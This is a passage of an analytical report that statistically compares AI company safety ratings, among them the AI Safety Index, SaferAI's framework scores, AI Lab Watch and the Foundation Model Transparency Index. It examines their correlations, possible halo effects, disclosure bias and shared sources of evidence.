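The six domains form 15 pairs. Because the letter grades produce many ties, Pearson's coefficient suits them better than a rank correlation. For example, if we multiply each company's deviation from the average in risk assessment by its deviation in safety frameworks, the products for the nine companies add up to 8.03. The squared deviations add up to 9.25 for risk assessment and 7.76 for safety frameworks, so r = 8.03 / √(9.25 × 7.76) = 0.95. The same steps give the rest of the table.

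| | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 0.95 | | | | |
| Existential safety | 0.91 | 0.85 | | | |
| Governance | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | | |
| Information sharing | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | |
| Current harms | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The ten correlations that leave out current harms average 0.92. The five that include it average 0.72.

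A correlation of 0.92 is higher than most of the same-method correlations in Campbell and Fiske's examples, including those for children's ratings of their classmates. But all 15 coefficients come from a single same-method triangle, and there is no validity diagonal to compare them with. In the earlier notation, each one estimates S = ar + b. Since r cannot exceed 1, an S of 0.92 means that trait and method together account for at least 92 per cent of the variance, leaving at most 8 per cent for random error. The panel's averages are therefore quite precise, but 0.92 is equally consistent with the two extreme cases described earlier, in which a company's grades all reflect either one culture or one reputation.

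Two features of the data raise the figure regardless of what the grades measure. The first is that each domain grade is an average across reviewers. Suppose single reviewers' grades in two domains correlate at 0.70, with 70 per cent of their variance shared and the rest random error. Averaging four reviewers' grades in each domain would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the correlation to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.075) = 0.90. The institute does not publish how many reviewers graded each domain, so the size of this effect is unknown.

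The other is the gap in grades between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the other six companies. Two groups with very different grades produce a high correlation even if the order inside each group is random. Without the top three, existential safety can't be included in the calculation, because the other six all have an F. The other four domains (again leaving out current harms) still correlate at 0.81 on average, though much of that comes from Meta, which has the best grade of the six in all four.

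### Why current harms stands apart

Among those six companies, the average correlation between current harms and the same four domains is only 0.08. Most of the domain's apparent agreement with the rest of the Index therefore comes from the three leaders.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud account for most of the disagreement. Each got a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment. Across all nine companies, the current harms grade correlates at 0.74 with the average of the other five grades. Without Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the correlation is 0.94.

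Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai publish little about how they manage risk, and neither has a safety framework. Outside organisations ran the benchmarks in the current harms sheet, so those results don't depend on what a company writes. Alibaba Cloud's model had the best result on HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that tests whether a model resists harmful prompts, and Z.ai's did best on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break typical laws and company policies. The current harms domain could therefore differ from the others either because it uses a different method or because model safety is a separate trait. According to the grading sheets, Chinese rules also include requirements on refusal behaviour, which might raise a model's benchmark scores without any special effort by the company. DeepSeek's weaker results are some evidence against this, since the same rules apply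 to it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) shows the same pattern. That edition covered eight companies and had two fewer indicators for current harms. The other five domains correlated at 0.84 with one another and at 0.64 with current harms. The gap was 0.20 in both editions.

A comparison of the panel's grades with the test results shows that benchmarks alone do not decide the current harms grade. The table covers the eight companies with results on the four benchmark collections that the reviewers saw. A company's average rank is the mean of its ranks on the four collections, with ties sharing a rank. Higher scores are better, except on the collection from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit.

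| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS | Average rank | Panel's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | 2.1 | B- |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | 2.4 | C |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | 2.9 | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | 3.6 | C- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | 5.0 | F |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | 5.8 | C |
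| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | 6.3 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | 8.0 | F |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.73, with companies ranked from best to worst in both. xAI ties with Google DeepMind on three collections and does better on the fourth, yet the panel failed xAI and gave Google DeepMind a C, the same grade as OpenAI. This could be evidence of a halo effect, since Google DeepMind has the better reputation.

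But the reviewers also cited the mass generation of sexual images, including images of minors, with xAI's model Grok. Researchers quoted in the sheets estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, roughly 23,000 of them depicting children. Google also faced lawsuits over suicides, but several concerned Character.AI, a separate company with ties to Google, and the panel credited Google DeepMind with strong watermarking of AI-generated content. The difference between the two companies' grades is probably at least partly justified. Evidence from outside the four collections can matter a lot. Meta got a D- although the sheet had no results for its model on any of them, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury verdict over child safety.

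### Three leaders and a shifting remainder

An earlier comparison of five companies showed nearly the same order from one edition to the next. Adding the other three companies that appear in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions makes the order less consistent.

| Company | Winter score | Winter rank | Summer score | Summer rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
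| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 0.65 | 7 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5 | 0.88 | 5 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 6 | 1.32 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 7 | 0.47 | 8 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 8 | 0.87 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/504 = 0.79. For the bottom five companies alone, the sum is still 18, but ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, 57 would agree with the winter order at least that well, so the winter and summer rankings were practically unrelated below third place.

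Pearson's coefficient for all eight companies is 0.96, much higher than 0.79, because it reflects the size of the gap between the leaders and the rest. The Index is therefore reliable mainly in dividing the companies into these two groups.

Cumming (2025) stated in the title of *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the winter edition, that the top performers were widening the gap. In the next edition, the average distance between the three leaders and the same five companies grew from 1.28 points to 1.48, but the distance between third and fourth place shrank from 0.91 to 0.69 because Meta improved.

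In winter only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth, less than the usual step between one letter grade and the next, so small disagreements among reviewers could have put those five companies in almost any order. Some of the later changes in rank probably reflected real changes at the companies. Meta published a new version of its safety framework in April 2026 and a long safety report on its model Muse Spark, while xAI had the image scandal. The index also changed. The institute added indicators for incidents and military use, and a seventh reviewer, Robert Trager of Oxford University, joined the panel.

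It is also hard to tell why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed at the top. They may have kept better practices than the others. But most of the reviewers had graded the same companies six months before, and the results were public, so some may have started from their earlier grades and adjusted them. This would make the Index look more reliable than it is. A first-time reviewer would be a better check, but the panel had only one.

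### Is there a halo?

If a halo effect explains the 0.92, it could come from individual reviewers, or from the whole panel if its members share an opinion of a company before they start grading.

The institute's procedure limits individual halo because not every reviewer graded every domain, and one person's general impression can link two domains only if that person graded both. The institute does not say who graded what, but suppose that the technical specialists mostly graded risk assessment and existential safety, while the governance experts mostly graded frameworks, governance and information sharing. Individual halo should then produce higher correlations within those two groups of domains than between them. The four pairs within the groups average 0.93 and the six pairs between them average 0.92. Under this guess, the small difference does not support the idea that individual halo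 is the main cause of the high correlations.

The panel also criticised the companies at the top. Its members condemned Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause development unilaterally, and one objected to its military work. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had worse records on whistleblowing than their policies suggest. OpenAI overtook Anthropic in risk assessment, although both have a C+ there. The risk assessment and current harms grades have the lowest correlation of any pair, 0.60, even though their scales use nearly the same words about how well a company controls serious harms. That similarity should make it easier for a general impression to spread from one grade to the other.

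A halo effect shared by the graders is harder to rule out, because it could appear no matter who graded which domain. The seven graders work on AI safety and governance, so they have probably heard much the same things about these companies.

The grading sheets also link grades across domains without any halo effect. All reviewers worked from the same evidence, in which a company's silence can count against it several times. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have entries such as "Not Mentioned" for their tests of dangerous capabilities. None of the three has a public safety framework, and they disclose little about their models' instructions and intended behaviour. The institute concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In governance, the reviewers disagreed about what silence means. Some saw little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others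 pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation there. All three got an F, while Alibaba Cloud, where the reviewers noted retaliation against a whistleblower who had reported sexual assault, got a D-.

If disclosure drives all the grades, information sharing should be the domain that correlates most highly with the others. In summer 2026 it was, and its average correlation with the other four domains was 0.95 (excluding current harms). In winter 2025 it ranked second to last, at 0.79, and risk assessment ranked first, at 0.91. The evidence for a general disclosure effect is therefore mixed.

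Errors in the sheets would also reach every reviewer. For example, the sheet on safety incidents lists emergency drills and tested procedures for withdrawing a model under Alibaba Cloud, citing an answer to the company survey. But according to the same report, Alibaba Cloud did not submit the survey. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as an answer printed under the wrong company. Even so, averaging reviewers' grades reduces only the errors they make separately, so it would not correct an error in the sheet they all read.

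Individual reviewers' grades could settle part of the question, but the institute keeps them confidential. That presumably lets reviewers be frank, and it protects them from pressure by companies. But outsiders can't calculate how well reviewers agree, which is usually the first thing to ask about a panel. A domain average of 2.0 could come from four reviewers who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F.

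If the individual grades were available, a small multitrait-multimethod matrix could treat reviewers as the methods and domains as the traits. Correlating one reviewer's grades in two domains would give S, and correlating two reviewers' grades in different domains would give N. The difference between S and N would estimate individual halo. If S were 0.80 and N 0.50, the reviewers' personal impressions would matter a great deal, but if S were 0.80 and N 0.78, they would hardly matter. The institute could publish these averages without naming reviewers. The averages would not show the effects of shared evidence or shared reputation, which raise S and N together.

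### Credit for cooperating and for agreeing

Some indicators make the rating method part of the score. For example, companies get credit under information sharing for answering the institute's own survey. Answering is a form of openness, so there is some reason to include it, but it also reflects the company's relationship with this rater. A company that declines all questionnaires from advocacy groups as a matter of policy would lose credit whatever its safety practices.

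The direct effect is small. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on one of them would raise the domain score by 0.40 points and the overall score by 0.07. That could not explain xAI's overall drop of 0.52 after it stopped answering. But 0.07 is larger than three of the four gaps between adjacent companies in the bottom five in winter, and much larger than the 0.01 between Z.ai, which answered in 2026, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

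The survey answers also affect grades indirectly, because they serve as evidence elsewhere in the index. Google DeepMind and Meta used the survey to share details of their whistleblowing policies, which are relevant to governance, and the sheet on external testing relies heavily on survey answers. Between the two editions, Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+ when it began answering the survey, and xAI's fell from C to D when it stopped. But Z.ai's grade also fell, from C- to D, even though it answered in 2026, so the survey can't be the only reason these grades changed.

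Another indicator in the same domain records whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Signing means accepting the institute's view on a disputed policy question, and careful people can reject that view, for example because they doubt that governments could enforce a ban. The indicator is a rather odd measure of transparency, and it gives companies that share the institute's outlook a small advantage that other raters would have no reason to give.

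The same difficulty affects judgments that look more neutral. The panel harshly criticized companies that had made their promises to pause conditional on what competitors do, and argued that a pause should be a unilateral commitment. Someone who thinks a unilateral pause would merely let a less careful company take the lead might regard the conditional promise as more responsible. On that view, the panel is giving companies lower grades for disagreeing with it. The panel could reasonably reply that a company reveals its safety culture when it withdraws a safety promise under competitive pressure. The grade may therefore reflect both the company's safety culture and the reviewers' opinions about policy, and a single average cannot separate them.

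## Scores coded from company documents

The *AI Safety Index* panel decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so its members' policy opinions can affect the grades. Coders who check documents against a fixed list of criteria have less room for opinion. If the coders and the panel rank the companies similarly, the panel's opinions are a less likely explanation for the agreement, although they may agree because they read the same documents.

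Four ratings score companies entirely or mostly from company documents: SaferAI's study of safety frameworks, Stanford's transparency index, the study of White House commitments by Wang and colleagues, and AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that one person ran until September 2025.

### From document to score

Stelling and colleagues adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored 12 companies on each criterion, for 780 judgments in all, using a seven-step scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the matter, and 50 means it covers the matter moderately well but leaves important gaps. One criterion is whether the company defines how much risk it will accept in each domain. Meta got 75 per cent for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent because its framework refers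 to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. A promise that begins "we may consider" scores lower than one that begins "we will".

The criteria have different weights, but their four dimensions (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks) count equally. Total scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest existing score on every criterion would score 51 per cent.

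SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also covered model cards and research papers. SaferAI later dropped these, partly because large companies publish more and would have gained from it. That removes one advantage of size, but a company's willingness to write at length still affects its score. Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74 per cent, because it wrote nearly three pages of detail and named its encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had implemented "appropriate" standards, and got zero. xAI's security may be worse, but a company with excellent security and a terse policy would also have got zero.

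One researcher scored three dimensions of the frameworks, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. Nobody scored the frameworks twice independently, but the paper includes two versions of some scores, which hint at the noise. OpenAI leads Meta on risk analysis by 28 to 27 in the main results, while Meta leads by 30 to 25 in the appendix. G42's governance score is 38 in one place and 42 in another. The overall order of the 12 companies is the same in both versions.

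These scores describe frameworks from 2025. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures disclosure in general, not safety in particular. It scores companies out of 100 on indicators covering the data and computing power behind their main model, the model's properties, and its use after release. The average for 13 companies was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14. Seven companies wrote their own disclosure reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the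 rating process.

AI Lab Watch (2025) is partly document coding and partly expert opinion. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, used public information to score seven companies on lists of desirable actions in seven categories. The category weights range from 27 per cent of the total for risk assessment to 6 per cent for planning. He calls the scores and weights largely judgment calls and says he endorses the words on the site more than the numbers. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

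The table shows the companies that appear in at least two of these ratings or the Index. Places in the Transparency Index follow the order in which the paper lists companies within its high, middle and low groups. This order is consistent with every comparison in the paper's text.

| Company | SaferAI score | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency Index, place among 13 | *AI Safety Index*, December 2025 |
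|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 4 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 7 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 5 | 2.08 |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 9 | 1.10 |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 12 (tied) | 1.17 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 3% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | 6 | – |
| DeepSeek | – | 1% | 8 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 10 | 0.98 |
| Mistral | – | – | 11 | – |

### Agreement between pairs of ratings

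None of the raters publishes correlations with the others, so all coefficients from here on were calculated for this report. For each pair of ratings, the companies that both cover are re-ranked from 1, with ties sharing a rank, and Spearman's formula gives the coefficient from the sum of the squared rank differences (Σd²).

| Pair of ratings | Companies in common (n) | Σd² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
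| *AI Safety Index* and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 4 | 0.89 |
| AI Lab Watch and Transparency Index | 6 | 6 | 0.83 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 6.5 | 0.81 |
| *AI Safety Index* and Transparency Index | 7 | 16 | 0.71 |
| *AI Safety Index* and SaferAI | 5 | 6 | 0.70 |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 16 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.75. The Future of Life Institute ranked the six companies that AI Lab Watch also covers in the same order in July 2025 as in December, so either edition gives the same first and fifth rows. With the July 2026 grades, the Index's correlations become 0.94 with AI Lab Watch, 0.90 with SaferAI and 0.79 with the Transparency Index, mainly because Meta overtook xAI.

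Much of the agreement is about Anthropic, which comes first in every row of the table. For the five companies that appear in all four ratings (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the average correlation is 0.78. Without Anthropic, it falls to 0.57.

Small differences in scores can also change the correlation substantially. SaferAI scored Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind had scored one point above Meta instead, the correlation between SaferAI's scores and the Index's would have been 0.90 rather than 0.70.

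### Where the ratings part

The average of 0.75 would indicate decent convergent validity if all four ratings measured the same thing. Discriminant validity also requires the ratings to differ where the traits differ.

One such difference concerns Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives Meta's written framework 21 per cent and Google DeepMind's 20, whereas AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 21, and the Index's panel has always placed Google DeepMind well ahead. Meta's lead on SaferAI's ratings comes from risk analysis (27 per cent against 21) and governance (15 against 11), while Google DeepMind does better on treating risks (27 against 20). Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios and how they could unfold, which earned it 41 per cent for risk modelling against Google DeepMind's 13. Google DeepMind also lost points when it rewrote its framework during the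 study, replacing the names of three councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI's researchers attribute the disagreement with the other raters to the wider range of evidence those raters count. Meta's one-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference between the frameworks, but SaferAI's near tie is still very different from the 16-point gap on AI Lab Watch.

The position of the large developers is a clearer case. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all members of the Frontier Model Forum. The averages below are for these six and for the other companies in each rating.

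| Rating | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 74.4% (6 companies) | 40.7% (10) |
| SaferAI, safety frameworks | 24.0% (6) | 14.2% (6) |
| Transparency Index | about 38 (5) | about 42 (8) |

The transparency averages are estimates based on the paper's group averages, with Meta assigned 30, the average of the three companies the paper groups it with. Forum members kept the White House commitments far better than other companies and had more detailed frameworks, but they were no more transparent. The top three places went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses. Two of those are far smaller than any Forum member, except perhaps Anthropic in its early years, so money alone cannot explain transparency. The researchers suggest that the large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to stand out. According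 to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google and OpenAI received no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

This pattern hardly shows in the pairwise correlations, because SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the *AI Safety Index* do not cover IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs. Every coefficient for the Transparency Index therefore comes from the other companies, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are near the top of that group. Adding IBM to any of the three safety ratings would test the relationship between transparency and safety much better.

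A closer comparison is possible because the Index has its own domain for information sharing. If both ratings measure transparency, the Transparency Index should correlate more with that domain than with the other five. For the seven companies that it shares with the December 2025 edition, the grades published by the Future of Life Institute give these rank correlations:

| *AI Safety Index* domain | Correlation with the Transparency Index |
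|---|---|
| Current harms | 0.96 |
| Existential safety | 0.87 |
| Risk assessment | 0.84 |
| Governance and accountability | 0.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.72 |
| Information sharing | 0.63 |

The matching domain comes last, mostly because of xAI, which got a C for information sharing from the panel but shares last place for transparency. Without xAI, the coefficient rises to 0.89. AI Lab Watch also gave xAI a fairly high 28 per cent for sharing information about risks. The safety raters and the Stanford team seem to mean different things by transparency. The safety raters reward companies for publishing their models' instructions, reporting incidents and acknowledging dangers, while the Stanford team also asks about training data, labour and energy use. In July 2026 the matching domain did a little better, but its coefficient of 0.75 was still below the average of 0.80 for the other five.

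The Transparency Index's rankings change between editions, unlike those from the panel's grades. Among the six companies present in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. The rank correlation between the two years is −0.66 (Σd² = 58, n = 6). Some of the reversal is due to new indicators, but it would be odd for scores based on reputation to move like this, since the companies' public images did not reverse in two years. Coding many specific disclosures therefore probably limits halo.

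### How much do the coders separate the traits?

SaferAI's four dimensions, like the panel's six domains, can show how strongly different traits correlate when the same people score them. The Pearson coefficients across the 12 companies are as follows.

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 0.91 | | |
| Treatment | 0.56 | 0.55 | |
| Governance | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

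SaferAI's average correlation is 0.60, compared with 0.92 for the panel's domains, excluding current harms. The choice of companies does not explain the difference, because for the five companies in both ratings, SaferAI's average is 0.50 and the panel's in July 2026 is again 0.92.

That is surprising, because SaferAI's dimensions are all parts of one written policy, while the panel's domains range from legal structure to research on extreme risks and should have less in common. One explanation is that reviewers form a general impression of a company, and fixed criteria limit its effect on their scores. SaferAI's division of labour may also have lowered the correlations, since a different person did the first scoring of governance, which has the lowest correlations with identification and analysis. But the panel's domain grades are averages over several reviewers, which removes random error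 and raises correlations. The two versions in the paper suggest that SaferAI's scores contain more of that error. A company could also do well in practice in every area and still have an uneven policy document. So the 0.60 shows that coders can tell parts of a framework apart, and it makes a halo effect in the panel's grades more plausible without proving it.

### A small matrix from published scores

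AI Lab Watch and the Index share enough categories for a small multitrait-multimethod matrix. Both score risk assessment and information sharing. They match more loosely on safety research, because only two of the four indicators in the Index's existential safety domain cover safety research and support for outside researchers, which AI Lab Watch scores under "boosting safety research". The matrix covers the six companies that both rate and uses the July 2025 Index, which is from the same month as the AI Lab Watch scores. The entries are rank correlations, and the bold numbers form the validity diagonal.

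| | Panel: risk assessment | Panel: information sharing | Panel: existential safety | AI Lab Watch: risk assessment | AI Lab Watch: information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: information sharing | 0.88 | | | | |
| Panel: existential safety | 0.69 | 0.77 | | | |
| AI Lab Watch: risk assessment | **0.96** | 0.97 | 0.69 | | |
| AI Lab Watch: information sharing | 0.72 | **0.88** | 0.51 | 0.87 | |
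| AI Lab Watch: safety research | 0.93 | 0.81 | **0.85** | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The first of these calculations compares two rankings of the six companies. The panel's ranking on risk assessment is Anthropic 1, OpenAI 2, Google DeepMind 3, Meta 4, and xAI and DeepSeek tied at 5.5. AI Lab Watch's ranking is Anthropic 1, OpenAI 2, Google DeepMind 3, Meta and xAI tied at 4.5, and DeepSeek 6. Because there are ties, Spearman's coefficient is calculated as Pearson's coefficient on the ranks, which gives 16.25/17 = 0.96.

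The validities average 0.89, so the matrix easily passes Campbell and Fiske's first test. Their second test requires each validity to exceed four correlations that share neither trait nor method. Each of the three validities is lower than one of its four. For example, the panel's grade for information sharing correlates more strongly with Stein-Perlman's score for risk assessment (0.97) than with his score for information sharing (0.88).

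The average correlation is 0.76 between different traits scored by the same method (S in the earlier notation) and 0.77 between different traits scored by different methods (N). The difference S − N, which estimates the distortion specific to each method, is near zero, so either the two methods add little distortion or they distort in the same direction. The gap between the validities and N, which estimates how much of the trait variance is specific to a single trait, is 0.12. Most of the agreement is therefore in N, where the effects of a single safety culture, a common reputation and a common set of documents are indistinguishable.

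Even the 0.12 depends on which year's grades are used. With the panel's July 2026 grades in place of its July 2025 grades, the validities average 0.83 and N averages 0.86. The AI Lab Watch scores were a year old by then, which should lower the validities but should lower N about as much. A cautious reading is that the two ratings agree on which companies are better but share almost no information about what each company is better at.

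### Who uses whose material

The algebra of the matrix treats the raters as separate methods. In practice they borrow from one another.

| Rating | Source of the material | What the rating takes |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Index*, safety frameworks | SaferAI | Indicators and underlying evidence |
| *AI Safety Index*, existential safety | AI Lab Watch | Record of companies' safety research, which the institute updates and extends |
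| *AI Safety Index*, governance | AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks | Support for the analysis of whistleblowing policies |
| *AI Safety Index*, current harms | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which also publishes the Transparency Index | Two of four benchmark collections |
| SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | A finding about capability thresholds that xAI dropped from its framework |
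| SaferAI | G42 | Nothing, but SaferAI helped to write the framework that it scored |
| White House study | Transparency Index | Two authors and the inspiration for the method |
| Transparency Index | The companies | Disclosure reports from seven of the 13 |

The existential safety row affects the small matrix directly. If the Index already drew on AI Lab Watch's list of research in July 2025, as it did in 2026, the validity of 0.85 is partly the correlation of one source with itself. A list of published papers is factual, so two raters who count the same papers ought to agree. But their ratings would also share any error or omission in the list, as well as the decision to treat published papers as a good sign of safety.

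If shared evidence drives the agreement between SaferAI's ratings and the panel's, they should agree most on safety frameworks, the one domain that uses SaferAI's evidence. In December 2025, however, SaferAI's total correlated at 0.58 with the panel's grade for safety frameworks and at 0.71 on average with its grades for the other five domains. The panel had given Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for frameworks, although SaferAI scored Google DeepMind's framework 13 points below OpenAI's. In July 2026 the correlations were 0.90 for frameworks and 0.80 for the other domains. Both comparisons are unreliable because they cover only five companies and use a coarse letter scale. Still, the reviewers evidently do their own scoring, as the institute says. It is unknown why they graded Google DeepMind the same as the other two in 2025, but its general standing is one possible reason.

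The reviewers also look beyond the documents. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D- for safety frameworks in 2026, although neither had a framework, because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic.

### Disclosure as a common cause

Besides sharing borrowed material, the ratings all depend on what the companies choose to publish, so a company that doesn't disclose something can lose points for it in every rating.

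SaferAI's sample lets us estimate the size of the effect because it leaves out companies that have no framework. Z.ai and Mistral promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but have not published it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the commitments. If SaferAI had given every company without a framework a zero, the correlation with the December 2025 Index would cover eight companies and rise from 0.70 to 0.81. The correlation with the July 2025 Index would cover seven and rise to 0.88. The added companies, at most three in each case, are at the bottom of both lists because they have published no framework, so they add no new evidence about how anybody handles risk.

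The same effect appears within a single rating, AI Lab Watch. Of its 49 category scores for July 2025, 18 are zero, and most of those belong to Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Five of the seven companies score zero on preparing to protect their models against the most capable attackers. The Future of Life Institute left this subject out of its Index because companies rarely disclose it.

One can try to remove disclosure statistically, using the Transparency Index as a measure of it. A partial correlation estimates how far two ratings agree apart from what each has in common with a third. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two ratings, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with the third, it is

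(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

SaferAI's study and the Index have five companies in common. For these companies, the correlation between the two sets of ratings (r₁₂) is 0.70, and their correlations with the Transparency Index are 0.70 and 0.80. The partial correlation, controlling for the Transparency Index, is (0.70 − 0.56) / √(0.51 × 0.36) = 0.33. For the Index and AI Lab Watch, which have six companies in common, r₁₂ is 0.89, the correlations with the Transparency Index are 0.71 and 0.83, and the partial correlation is 0.75.

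Disclosure could therefore explain much of the agreement between the panel and SaferAI, which both read frameworks, but not most of the agreement between the panel and AI Lab Watch. The rest of the agreement with AI Lab Watch might reflect real differences between companies' practices, such as safety research, which both ratings count, or it might reflect a shared outlook. Stein-Perlman writes that he worries about AI causing an existential catastrophe, as do several panel members, so they are likely to value the same actions and notice the same companies.

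These partial correlations have two weaknesses besides the tiny samples. First, the Transparency Index covers many things unrelated to safety, so it measures safety disclosure poorly, and controlling for it leaves some of the effect of disclosure in the correlations. Second, controlling for it may remove part of the trait, because a company with a good safety culture would probably be more open about its risks. In the earlier equations, disclosure belongs to the method share b if companies publish for commercial or legal reasons and to the trait share a if they publish because they take safety seriously. The middling transparency of the large developers suggests that commercial reasons matter a lot.

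Unequal disclosure can also reduce agreement among ratings. SaferAI's researchers found that a company outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 24 of their 65 criteria. They suggest that companies under less scrutiny may find it easier to publish ambitious promises. If so, a rating based on documents would place such companies higher than a rating based on conduct would.

### Could the ratings fill a culture cell?

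SaferAI's governance dimension includes three criteria for risk culture, and the Index has an indicator for reporting culture. These are the only parts of the published ratings that address safety culture by that name or a similar one. If they matched, they would give one validity coefficient for safety culture.

SaferAI's first criterion is the tone that leaders set. Anthropic, Amazon, G42 and xAI got 50 per cent for it, while Meta and Google DeepMind got 10 per cent. The second is awareness of risk in daily work. Nine of the 12 companies got 10 per cent or less, and NVIDIA got the highest score, 75 per cent, partly for committing to regular safety drills. The third is the freedom to speak up. Anthropic got 90 per cent because its policy lets staff report anonymously, forbids retaliation and rules out non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

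The closest published counterpart in the Index is its governance and accountability grade. The five companies in both ratings scored as follows.

| Company | SaferAI: freedom to speak up | Panel: governance, December 2025 | Panel: governance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | B- | B |
| xAI | 75% | D | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | C- | C- |
| Meta | 10% or less | D | D+ |

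The rank correlation is 0.50 for December and 0.36 for July, with Google DeepMind and Meta tied in SaferAI's column. xAI causes nearly all the disagreement, and without it the correlation is 0.95 in both editions. xAI's framework promises protection for whistleblowers, including those who go to government agencies about imminent threats. But the panel gave the company a failing grade on governance, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Both assessments could be right, because a coder reading the framework judges what xAI has promised rather than the company's overall record, which is what the reviewers judge.

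SaferAI gave OpenAI only 25 per cent because the company's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but does not promise protection from retaliation. OpenAI is one of two companies that have published their own whistleblowing policy, but SaferAI reads only the framework, so it did not consider that policy. Part of the culture score therefore depends on which document a company puts its promises in.

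The governance grade is a poor stand-in for reporting culture because it also covers legal structure and two indicators on the whistleblowing policy itself. The panel's reviewers give only one letter grade for the whole domain. SaferAI publishes its criterion scores, so the comparison lacks only the panel's grade for reporting culture. The institute could supply it by asking its governance reviewers for a separate letter grade on reporting culture and publishing the average.

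With that letter, one could build a matrix of two traits, speaking up and risk assessment, each measured by both SaferAI's scores and the panel's grades. The important comparison would be whether the panel's letter for reporting culture agrees more with SaferAI's speak-up score than with its score for identifying risks. If it agreed equally with both, the letter would add nothing to the panel's general impression of the company.

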